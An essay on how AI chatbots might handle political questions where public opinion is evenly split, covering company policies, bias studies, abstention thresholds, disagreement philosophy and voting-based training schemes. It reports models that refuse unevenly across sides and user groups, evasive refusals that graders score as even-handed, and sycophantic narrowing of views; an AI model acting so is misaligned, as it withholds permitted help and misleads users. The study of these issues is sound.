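People's opinions already depend partly on chance. Someone may favour a government health system because of a persuasive teacher, and we don't expect teachers to check public opinion before sharing their views. But teachers hold many different views, so their influence partly cancels out. Nothing similar offsets the influence of a single popular model unless its competitors lean the other way, and many don't.

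Accidental influence is not obviously worse than deliberate influence, however. If a company deliberately chose the side that suited its business, most people would object even more strongly. The objection to accidental influence therefore seems to rest on the broader principle that a company should not push millions of people one way on a public controversy without a reason both sides could accept. A panel's 51-49 vote is not such a reason, and for many people a 65-35 vote would not be either.

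Even if all its premises are true, the argument only rules out a model always taking the same side. A model that described the division of opinion, or picked a side at random in each conversation, would also avoid pushing everyone in the same direction.

### What the current rules say

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) wanted its models to discuss moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, "without taking a stance". But it wanted them to say clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. They were also to follow the evidence on factual questions and answer plainly when there was no "valid opposing perspective".

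OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values, including harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that models can still take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, they should not adopt a viewpoint by guessing what the user would like. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions line by line and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". Mowshowitz also argues that many of the new examples are too easy to guide a model through hard cases.

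In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the rewrite, OpenAI pledges never to deliberately compromise objectivity through the instructions that accompany ChatGPT conversations. Companies that build on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In one example from the October 2025 rules, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action and the model complies, even though the user may not know about the instruction.

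Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", which Fortune (2025) describes as treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. The company trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the character and values it wants them to have. This document has final authority, and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, mainly those where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous.

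OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests for political bias. OpenAI's October 2025 test checks whether ChatGPT presents political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers only one side. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* criticises the company for never defining the bias it set out to measure. Anthropic's November 2025 test compares a model's replies to matched requests from opposite political sides. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* gives scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

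A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the models the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A lean that arose by chance would probably not break that rule, because it covers only intentional encoding, but it might still conflict with the general requirement of neutrality.

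These rules depend on whether a question is moral, political or contested, not on how evenly opinion divides. OpenAI's examples of questions that need a balanced answer include euthanasia and higher taxes on the wealthy, yet Gallup has found clear American majorities on one side of each. Under the October 2025 rules, a model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This is the closest the rules come to measuring opinion, but it affects only how much space each side gets and doesn't determine when a model should abstain.

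### What users of different parties notice

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven and thought it milder. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, followed by those from Elon Musk's xAI.

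Like the agreement among competing models, this pattern points to a shared lean rather than to the luck of separate panels.

The researchers then instructed models to be neutral. People found the resulting answers less biased and better, trusted them more, and said they were more likely to use the model. On the death penalty, for example, an Alibaba model had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model with the neutral instruction gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that states remain divided.

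That is good evidence that users like a model to avoid taking sides, but it doesn't show that they like silence, since the neutral answer contained a lot of information. An answer can also look neutral and be wrong. Hall calls neutrality "not a panacea" and points out that people may see bias in an accurate statement.

### A threshold for taking a side

The argument from arbitrariness applies only while chance could have produced the majority. It therefore suggests a rule: abstain unless the majority is too large for sampling error or a skewed pool to explain. If both kinds of error roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, the model may take the side of a panel's majority when

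panel share − 50% > 1.645 × √(sampling error² + pool error²)

The sampling error is 50/√n percentage points for a panel of n people judging independently. The pool error is the typical gap between support in the pool and support among the public. The factor of 1.645 keeps the chance of siding with a minority to at most 5 percent, even when the public is almost exactly divided.

A developer can't measure its pool error directly, but election polls give a rough idea of the size. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls typically miss by 3.5 points, though sampling error alone would give about 1.8. The other sources of error therefore contribute √(3.5² − 1.8²), or 3 points. Pollsters work hard to match their samples to the public, so 5 points may be more realistic for a pool of annotators. The table shows the support a panel must report before the model may take a side.

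| People on the panel | No pool error | Pool error of 3 points | Pool error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 59.6% | 61.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

Hiring more than about 1,000 annotators barely lowers the threshold further unless the pool matches the public. The money would be better spent on finding out how the pool differs from the public.

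The rule sometimes makes the model abstain when a majority exists. With a panel of 1,000 and a pool error of 3 points, the model would abstain about 10 percent of the time when 60 percent of the public supports A, and about 57 percent of the time when 55 percent does. As with any abstention band, the model's behavior is also unstable near the edges, where a small change in measured support can switch it between abstaining and taking a side.

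Election recounts use much narrower thresholds. Florida and Pennsylvania, for example, automatically recount statewide races when the margin is half a percentage point or less. The 55.6 percent threshold corresponds to a margin of about 11 points, more than twenty times as wide. The threshold for a recount can be this narrow because officials only reread the same ballots.

Supermajority rules are closer in size but serve a different purpose. Florida requires 60 percent for an amendment to its constitution, and in 2024 an abortion rights amendment failed there with 57 percent, even though a clear majority had supported it. The state sets a high bar so that its constitution changes only with broad agreement, and when a proposal falls short, the existing law stays. A model can apply the same bar to both sides and abstain when neither reaches it. A flat 60 percent requirement would clear every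 threshold in the table for panels of 1,000 or more, and it is easier to explain than a formula.

A developer would first check whether evidence settles the question. If it does, the model would follow the evidence, whatever the panel thinks. On the remaining questions, the model would abstain unless a panel or a good poll had cleared a threshold the developer set in advance. Most questions users raise have neither a panel nor a good poll, so the model would abstain on most value disputes by default.

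Clearing the threshold removes only one objection to taking a side. In Gallup's 2010 survey, about 64 percent of those with an opinion preferred private insurance, a share large enough to pass every test in the table. A model could then have argued for private insurance without its choice of side depending on chance. It would still have had to avoid taking a side under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, because the question was contested.

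### Who gains from silence

Abstaining may favour the status quo. According to OpenAI's October 2025 rules, outright refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", and Hall has a similar worry about neutral answers. For example, someone who wants a government health system has to persuade others, and a model that persuades no one leaves the present system in place.

If chance among annotators determined the model's side, though, reformers would lose nothing on average from its abstention, because its answers would have opposed them as often as they supported them. Reformers have a better complaint if current models share a left lean, because abstention would then remove help that only they now get. But they would have to justify getting that help, and on an evenly split issue the other half of the public would reject most of the reasons they could give.

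### Who decides what is contested

Deciding which issues count as contested is also a stance. OpenAI's exceptions for slavery and genocide are easy to accept, but people disagree about what else belongs on the list. For example, many people consider abortion a fundamental violation of human rights, and many others think that banning it is one.

A numerical threshold leaves less to the developer's discretion, but somebody still chooses the population to poll and the wording of the question. Americans split evenly on health insurance in Gallup's question but not in Pew's, and a poll of another country could be lopsided in either direction. A threshold can also lead a model to abstain where abstaining is appalling. If chatbots had existed in 1850, a poll of American voters on slavery might well have been close enough for them to abstain.

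A developer needs some moral commitments that no poll can override, and Hall advises companies to decide which of their values are non-negotiable. Any list of such values will reflect somebody's morals, but the developer can at least publish it, along with the polls and thresholds it uses, so that people can see what it decided and object.

### Evenly split opinion on settled facts

A model should not abstain on whether antibiotics kill viruses just because the public is divided. Cases that mix facts with values are harder. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models for truthfulness produced a left-leaning bias, and warn that efforts to make models look unbiased could make them less truthful. A developer that kept adjusting its model until both parties called it neutral might end up removing accurate statements that one party disliked.

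On health insurance, it is better for a model to report the evidence on costs and waiting times, including where it is uncertain, and abstain only on the tradeoff between values. Some users will still see bias in the facts. Hall and his colleagues plan to test how people judge slant when the facts are clear, and Hall suspects that a plain factual tone may itself seem biased.

### Users who need a decision

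A voter who must decide on a health care ballot measure by tomorrow may find a balanced essay useless. The model can instead ask what matters most to the voter and work out which option fits, so that the voter's priorities decide the side rather than a panel. The answer may differ between a voter who most wants to keep a particular doctor and one who fears losing coverage along with a job.

This argument also gives no reason to avoid arguing for a side that the user names. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, a model should generally write a case for any position on request, whether about limits on building heights or the merits of taxation. A student preparing for a debate could ask for a case for both sides.

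Abstaining by default hides a model's unstable stance from most users but does not remove it. When a user insists that the model choose, the answer depends on whatever lean training left, which a new panel of raters might have reversed. OpenAI's October 2025 rules include an example in which the model tosses an imaginary coin instead.

### Uneven abstention

A model can favor one side without stating a view if it declines that side's requests less often. Suppose it declines 30 percent of requests to argue for a government system and 10 percent of requests to argue for private insurance. If equal numbers of users ask for each, it will write 90 arguments for private insurance for every 70 for a government system, a split of about 56 to 44.

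Refusals vary a good deal. Metaxa and Engler's weekly monitoring suggested that GPT-4.1 refused more questions about Israel in August 2025, during the attacks on Gaza. They also cite research in which Chinese models such as DeepSeek refused about a third of questions on topics politically sensitive in China. Other work they cite found that models refuse more often when users have less education, have weaker English or come from outside the United States, so the same policy of neutrality would give those users less information.

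Tests with matched requests can catch one-sided refusals, provided the grader detects evasive replies. Anthropic repeated part of its test on 250 prompts, with GPT-5 as the grader instead of a Claude model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders' ratings differed most for Llama 4. A high score for even-handedness can therefore include a fair number of one-sided refusals, so a developer that has its models abstain should count refusals separately for each side of an issue.

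## Stating the division openly

A model that takes no side can still tell users that people disagree, and how. It can report how the public divides, describe how strong the reasons on each side are, or say how confident it is in an answer. These are easy to confuse, because "it's about 50-50" could mean any of them. On health insurance, they might look like this beside a forced choice:

| Statement | Example | If support for private insurance falls from 48% to 46% and support for a government system rises from 46% to 48% |
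|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | "In November 2025, 48 percent of Americans preferred a system based on private insurance, and 46 percent a government-run one." | The figures become 46 and 48 percent |
| Reasons | "A government system can cover everyone. A private one offers more choice of plan. Which matters more depends on your values." | No change |
| Model's confidence | "I'm fairly sure a government system would leave fewer people uninsured. I'm less sure what it would do to waiting times." | No change |
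| Forced choice | "Private insurance." | The answer may become "A government system." |

Someone who reads 46 and 48 percent instead of 48 and 46 still learns that the country is about evenly divided, but a model forced to pick a side can reverse its answer completely.

The statements about reasons and confidence don't depend on the poll, but they can still depend on the annotators. Annotators who lean towards private insurance may prefer answers that give three reasons for it and one against, and training would then bias the model's summary of the arguments.

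### Should an even split make anyone unsure?

A 50-50 split among people doesn't necessarily mean a model should be 50 percent confident in each answer. Philosophers have debated a similar question about disagreement between peers, meaning people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

Suppose two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in past disagreements each has been right equally often. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. On this view, called the conciliatory view, if two forecasters with equally good records study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55 and 45 percent, each should move towards the other's estimate.

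Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a version called the equal weight view, on which a peer's conclusion counts as much as one's own. Elga imagines two friends who consider each other equally good judges but disagree about which horse won a race. Suppose one of them stays 70 percent confident of being right. After ten such disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right in seven and could conclude that they were the better judge. That conclusion would be absurd, because the only evidence for it would be that the two had disagreed.

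The equal weight view seems to require people to give up their convictions on almost every controversial subject. As Elga puts it, one could then form views "by simply sending out a poll". Elga denies that the view has this consequence and mentions several possible replies: the dispute may not be about facts, people may not have shared all their evidence, and many who disagree may not be peers. All of these apply to a poll on health insurance. Respondents differ in what they know, and much of their disagreement is about values. Nobody can show that two respondents are equally reliable on the value question, since, unlike with restaurant bills, there is no record of past answers to check.

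Others hold the steadfast view, that a person may sometimes keep their belief when a peer disagrees. On one version, which Elga calls the right-reasons view and links to Kelly (2006), whoever judged the evidence correctly may hold firm, and the other person should change their mind. In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that the equal weight view can make careless beliefs reasonable. Suppose the evidence makes a claim only 20 percent likely, but two peers carelessly arrive at 70 and 90 percent. Splitting the difference gives 80 percent, though the original evidence still supports only 20. Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, considers both the original evidence and what other people concluded from it.

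The debate is unresolved, which is especially awkward for the equal weight view. In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson (2013) points out that anyone who accepts the view has to become less confident in it, because some peers reject it.

Neither side's arguments justify setting a model's confidence to match a poll. Even conciliatory philosophers ask people to shift their views only towards those of people they have reason to consider peers. A random sample of the public is a less reliable source than the medical literature on whether antibiotics kill viruses, so a 50-50 poll on that question should leave the model's confidence almost unchanged.

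### What a close vote says about the answer

Condorcet's jury theorem might seem to give polls more authority, because it says that a large group of slightly reliable, independent voters is very likely to be right. Suppose each voter has a chance c of choosing the correct answer, and there is no other evidence. If one side leads by L votes, the odds that it is right are

(c / (1 − c))^L

Only the lead in votes matters, not the percentage. If c is 55 percent and 1,000 people split 510 to 490, the lead is 20 votes and the majority has a 98 percent chance of being right.

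But voters like that would rarely produce such a close result. About 550 of the 1,000 should choose the correct answer, and the chance that 510 or fewer do is below 1 percent. A near tie in a large group is therefore evidence that its members are barely better than a coin toss on this question or don't judge independently. A closer vote in a large group is weaker evidence about which answer is right.

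Independence fails easily. If every two voters' errors have a correlation of r, n voters provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.1, a thousand people are worth about 10, and no number of further people would raise that above 10. Opinions on health insurance are plainly not independent in this way, since people hear the same arguments from their party and their friends. AI judges can be worse. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine of them were worth about two independent votes because they tended to make the same mistakes. By the formula above, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.3.

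The theorem also applies only if the question has a correct answer. If someone prefers private insurance because they have a good plan through their employer, their vote shows what suits them. Adding up millions of such votes gives a good measure of how many people each system suits, but it doesn't show which system is fairer. Even if there is a correct answer about fairness, we can't check whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong. If they are more likely to be wrong, a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer than a smaller one.

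### Answers that cover a range of views

A model can also describe the main views without giving numbers. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time. An ideal answer includes every reasonable view. (They distinguish this from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives different answers in proportion to their support.)

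*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well eight models do this. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions on subjects such as health care, free speech and family life. For each of three questions, a participant wrote their own view, rated how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used these votes to group people with similar views. They counted a view as covered if the group that held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

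On average, the models covered 39 percent of the views on a question. Covering exactly one view per question would have scored 17 percent. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the figure to only 69 percent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test is also demanding, because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

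Sounding neutral is different from representing people's views, since a vague answer can avoid taking sides without expressing anyone's view. Among seven models that also appeared in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant, those that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With so few models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time, so it is weak evidence that the two aims conflict.

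Developers can train a model directly to cover a range of views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for each reference view that their answer matched, and for avoiding repetition. They paired each view in the answer with at most one reference view, so that a model couldn't earn credit for the same view several times. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27 out of 100 for coverage when they only asked it for a range of views, and 47 after training. A language model wrote the reference views and people later reviewed them, so the result doesn't show that the trained model covers what the public thinks.

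A model could also raise its coverage by inventing views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people hold or consider defensible. If people hold six views and a model lists five of them plus five invented ones, its coverage is 83 percent but its validity is 50 percent. In practice, models tested on *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, overestimated the number of viewpoints.

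When a user reveals an opinion, models systematically cover fewer views in their answers, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026). The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who mentions supporting private insurance might therefore hear less of the case for a government system, which is probably the part they know least about.

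### Reward models that keep the disagreement

To train a model to say that opinion on an issue is divided, a developer first has to know which issues divide people. An ordinary reward model doesn't show this, because it gives each answer a single score. Suppose half the annotators would score a defence of private insurance 9 out of 10 and the other half would score it 1, while everyone would give a balanced answer 5. Both answers average 5, so they would get the same score even though the annotators disagree about only one of them.

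Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) proposed reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. The defence of private insurance would then have a wide spread and the balanced answer a narrow one. A developer could treat a wide spread as a sign that the model should describe the disagreement. Alternatively, the developer could reward each answer according to the lower end of its distribution, which would favour the balanced answer by 5 to 1. That rule would also penalise a true statement that many annotators disliked, so it shouldn't apply to questions that evidence can settle.

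Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators may understand the instructions differently, so a wide spread does not always mean that people have opposing values. If a developer asks which answer is more "helpful", one annotator may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for practical steps. Their choices would look like a conflict of values, but the developer needs to write a clearer question.

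The distribution of opinion is also hard to infer from choices alone, because two firmly opposed camps can produce the same 51-49 split as a pool of undecided people. Only the first case justifies telling users that the public has two settled opinions.

### How well models know what people think

When a model relies on what it learned in training to state how the public divides on an issue, its estimates are far too rough to show which side leads if opinion is evenly split.

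Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, asked models to estimate how Americans had answered 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. Each question had four options, and the models estimated the answers of the whole public and of six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. On average, 14 percent of the answers in Claude Opus 4.6's estimates would have to move to another option to match the survey, compared with 27 percent for a guess that gave every option the same share.

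Merging the four options into two sides could reduce the error but not increase it. Even if the error halved to 7 points, a model could not distinguish a 51-49 split from a 58-42 split.

Accuracy also depends on how a researcher asks. When Grief-Albert and colleagues had ordinary chat models play individual respondents and added up the answers, the errors were 37 to 46 percent, well above those from guessing an equal split. Simulating respondents also worked poorly in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026), which compared an older model, GPT-4o-mini, with a survey of about 60,000 Americans on 84 policy questions across 20 demographic groups. Asking the model to estimate the distribution directly came closer to the survey than simulating 20 respondents in 77 percent of cases. The simulated respondents often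 all gave the same answer, which made divided groups look unanimous.

Late stages of training, such as preference training, may be part of the problem. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scores models' estimates of how people's answers are distributed. Guessing that every answer is equally common scores 0, and a perfect match scores 100. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41, and ten models scored below 0. Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The extra training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered them where people were most divided.

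Newer models are probably better at estimating how opinion is divided. Larger models scored higher on SimBench, and across eight models the scores correlated strongly with performance on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But a model that answered "50-50" to everything would appear highly accurate on evenly split issues, so researchers should also check whether it can recognise a 70-30 issue.

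A model with web access should look up and cite a good poll when one exists. If there is none, saying that opinion is probably divided would be more honest than giving a precise percentage. Gong and colleagues could predict about half of the variation in the model's error from a question's wording and the group it concerned, so a developer could let the model give rough figures only where its estimates are likely to be good.

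### False balance

Giving two sides equal space can suggest that the evidence for them is equally strong. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer allows this mistake. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". By the second test, the belief that antibiotics kill viruses could be included in an answer that presents a range of views.

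Keeping the three kinds of statement separate solves most of this problem. A model can write, "Many people believe that antibiotics kill viruses, but they don't." The first half reports an opinion and the second gives the evidence, and the two statements don't contradict each other. To train for this, a developer would have to change the definition so that popularity qualifies a view only when evidence can't settle the question.

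Mixed questions need the same separation. Saying "both sides have good points" about health insurance would hide which effects of each system are well established and which are uncertain.

### Whose opinion, and from when

"People are evenly divided" means little unless the model specifies which population it is describing. Americans under 35 and those over 55, for instance, lean in opposite directions on health insurance. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes a similar point about answers that present a range of views, which depend on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible.

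A model can reduce the problem by naming the population, as in "among American adults". The statement is then true for a reader in Brazil, though perhaps not useful. The model still has to choose a default population, and the user's own country is a sensible choice when the model knows it. Breaking the figures down by group is risky without a poll. In SimBench, the models' scores fell by about 10 points when they had to estimate the answers of people with a particular level of religious practice, and by 5 for political groups. In the role-playing test by Grief-Albert and colleagues, chat models also roughly doubled the differences between groups, so a model that describes "what Republicans think" from memory may well exaggerate how much they differ from other groups.

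Poll dates matter for the same reason. A model relying on Gallup's 2010 result would report a 27-point lead for private insurance, when the lead is now two points. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that their survey dates from 2019 while the models learned from text written as late as 2024 or 2025, and that nobody knows whether such models describe one period or a blend of several. Giving a poll's date makes an old figure easy to spot, but on subjects where opinion moves quickly the model should also search for a newer one.

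### Could the poll itself sway people?

Some users may join whichever side they hear is ahead, and the risk depends on how the result is worded. "More Americans prefer private insurance" and "Americans are about evenly divided" can both describe a 48-46 result, but the first presents one side as the winner. A two-point change would also reverse that statement, bringing back the instability that stating the division is meant to avoid. It is better to report both percentages and call the result roughly even.

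When one side has 65 percent support, reporting the split could sway a user. It is sometimes rational to give some weight to what many other people think, but popularity is a poor reason to change one's values. A model can therefore explain the arguments first and leave poll figures for users who ask about public opinion, or for questions where the level of support matters, such as whether a bill is likely to pass.

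### Long answers and short decisions

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six distinct views on gun control among their participants. Describing all six would take a long answer, which can be tiresome for someone who has to vote tomorrow. Two of the views, support for stricter laws and a mixed position, accounted for about 66 percent of participants, so a short answer can cover most people's views. But choosing views by popularity would here leave out the main case against stricter laws. On a two-sided issue, the model should include the best argument on each side before it adds variations.

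Even a short balanced answer still leaves the decision to the user. The model can then ask which side of the main tradeoff matters more to them. If the user won't choose and wants the model to decide, an honest description of the disagreement won't be enough.

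## Choosing a side by lot

When a user wants the model to decide, software can pick a side at random, using probabilities set by the developer, and the model then argues for that side. This method doesn't try to find the better side, but it lets the developer control how often users hear each one.

### Three kinds of draw

The most cautious scheme follows the panel's majority and tosses a fair coin only at an exact tie.

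Under random dictatorship, the developer picks one person at random from the pool and gives that person's favourite answer, so an answer's chance of being given equals the share of the pool who rank it first. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) that, with three or more options, this is the only rule that gives people no reason to lie about their preferences and never picks an option when there is another that everyone prefers.

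A lottery gives each possible answer a probability of being chosen. If one answer is drawn from each of two lotteries, the first lottery's majority margin is the share of people who prefer its answer minus the share who prefer the other. A lottery is maximal if its average margin is at least zero against every other lottery.

With two answers, the schemes give answer A these chances:

| Scheme | 50-50 | 51-49 | 60-40 |
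|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at a tie only | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Random dictatorship | 50% | 51% | 60% |
| Maximal lottery | any chance | 100% | 100% |

With two sides, the maximal lottery is majority rule. If A leads by a margin m, a lottery that picks A with probability w has an expected margin of −(1 − w)m against always picking A, so it loses unless w is 1. At an exact tie, m is zero and every lottery is maximal, so the developer still has to flip a coin to choose a side.

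So a maximal lottery does not prevent flips near a tie. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that under both maximal lotteries and standard training without a penalty, the model switches completely from one answer to the other when support moves from just below half to just above. Tossing a coin at ties hardly helps, because a panel of 1,000 drawn from a 51-49 pool ties only about 2 percent of the time.

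Random dictatorship removes the jump. Two panels of 1,000 from an evenly split pool differ by about 1.8 points on average, so the model's chance of arguing for A would also differ by about 1.8 points between them. The developer doesn't need a panel, since drawing a new person from the pool for each conversation makes the chance of arguing for A equal to A's share of support in the pool. If the pool leans two points away from the public, that chance is off by two points, instead of the model taking the wrong side every time. However, the model often argues for the less popular answer, doing so 40 percent of the time on a 60-40 issue.

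In practice, developers approximate maximal lotteries with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer to those of any rival model. Like standard training, it usually includes a penalty for leaving the reference model. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, define this penalised version, and for two answers their definition works out as

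ln(x / (1 − x)) = ln(a / (1 − a)) + (p − ½) / β

where x and a are again the trained and reference models' probabilities of giving A. With an even reference model and 51 percent support, the stance is 52.5 percent at β = 0.1 and 73 percent at β = 0.01. Standard training amplifies the same vote to 60 and 98 percent. Near an even split, then, Nash learning is about a quarter as sensitive at the same β, but it approaches the all-or-nothing result as β shrinks.

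### When majorities run in a circle

Maximal lotteries are more useful when there are three or more answers and no single one beats all the others. Suppose the candidates defend a private system, a government system and a mixture of the two, and annotators rank them like this:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Private | Mixed | Government |
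| 35% | Government | Private | Mixed |
| 25% | Mixed | Government | Private |

The 35 percent might dislike the mixture because they want one clear set of rules. Private beats mixed 75-25, mixed beats government 65-35, and government beats private 60-40. Every annotator has a consistent ranking, but whichever answer the model gives, a majority would prefer a different one.

In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery weights each answer in proportion to the margin between the other two. The margins here total 100 points, so each point becomes one percent. Private gets 30 percent because mixed beats government by 30 points, while mixed gets 20 percent and government 50. Against a rival that always answers "private", the lottery gives the mixed answer 20 percent of the time and loses by 50 points, and gives the government answer 50 percent of the time and wins by 20. Weighted by those frequencies,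 the loss and the gain are both 10 points, so they cancel. The same happens against a rival that always gives either of the other two answers.

| Answer | Standard training, no penalty | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 100% | 40% | 30% |
| Government | 0% | 35% | 50% |
| Mixed | 0% | 25% | 20% |

Standard training picks the private answer because it has the highest average win rate, 57.5 percent.

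Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small model, to name its favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population, then trained one copy of the model with a reward model and another with a method that approximates a maximal lottery. When the population's preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, the copy trained with the lottery method named red, green and blue about a third of the time each. The copy trained with the reward model always said green, even though no colour was more popular than the others, so chance differences in training had decided its answer.

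In another test, three-fifths of the population ranked blue first, then red, then green, and the rest ranked red first, then green, then blue. The maximal-lottery copy almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite. The standard copy almost always answered red, which had a higher average win rate than blue because everyone preferred it to green. When green was no longer an option, the standard copy switched to blue.

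These results confirm the theory in a very simple setting. The answers were single words, and the researchers drew a tenth of each training batch uniformly from the three colours so that the model kept trying all of them. They did not test whether the method affected the quality of longer answers.

Small changes in group sizes can also shift a maximal lottery sharply when preferences form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a cycle of this type requires every group to be smaller than half. Suppose the three groups in the health care example make up 49, 30 and 21 percent. The maximal lottery then gives the private answer 40 percent of the time. If the groups change to 51, 29 and 20 percent, the private answer has an outright majority and the lottery always gives it. This two-point change raises the private answer's probability by 60 points, compared with two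 points under random dictatorship. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports similar sensitivity to the mix of groups in a population, and proposes choosing the lottery that does best in the worst case over a range of plausible mixes.

Extra support can hurt an answer. Suppose each of three answers beats the next 60-40, so that the lottery gives each a third. If the private answer's lead over the mixed one grows to 70-30 and nothing else changes, the private answer's chance falls to 25 percent. The government answer, which still beats the private one, becomes more likely. Holliday and colleagues prove that Nash learning can have this effect only when the penalty is below a certain strength, and that direct preference optimization (DPO) never does. They also show that the result of Nash learning can depend on the order in which a developer trains on two batches of judgements,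 even though the method is meant to remove such accidents.

### A compromise answer changes the comparison

The choice of scheme matters most when the candidates include a balanced answer. In the earlier example, only 10 percent of annotators ranked the balanced answer first, but a 55-45 majority preferred it to each partisan answer. A maximal lottery would always select the balanced answer, while random dictatorship would select it 10 percent of the time and a partisan answer the other 90 percent.

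Random dictatorship can do much worse when there are many answers. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that with m answers, the best one can benefit people almost m times as much, on average, as one drawn this way. This can happen when everyone has a different favourite but nearly everyone would be happy with the same compromise. Maximal lotteries do much better in the worst case. According to Halpern and colleagues, their loss in that case is about as small as any method can achieve from anonymous pairwise comparisons.

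A developer who can offer a balanced answer therefore has little reason to choose randomly among people's first choices. Random dictatorship makes more sense when a user insists on an answer that picks one of two sides.

### Training for proportional answers

A developer who wants stances to match support shares can try to train the model that way. Soft preference learning, the proposal by Slocum and colleagues mentioned earlier, gives variety its own weight, α, and leaves β to control closeness to the reference model:

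ln(x / (1 − x)) = (β/α) ln(a / (1 − a)) + (1/α) ln(p / (1 − p))

Standard training is the special case in which α equals β. When α is 1, the panel's log-odds are unchanged, so an even reference model and a 51-49 panel produce a stance of 51 percent. The reference model's lean still affects the stance, but only in proportion to β. At β = 0.1, a 70-30 reference model and an evenly split panel produce a stance of 52 percent, compared with 70 percent under standard training.

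But α rewards every kind of variety, including odd wording and wrong answers. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, quality eventually fell as α rose, and the best results came from values between standard training and full proportionality. On easy school maths problems, even small increases in α lowered the share of correct first tries, from 34 percent with standard training to 24 percent with α at 1.1 times β and 22 percent at 1.2 times β. Proportional output at β = 0.1 needs an α ten times β.

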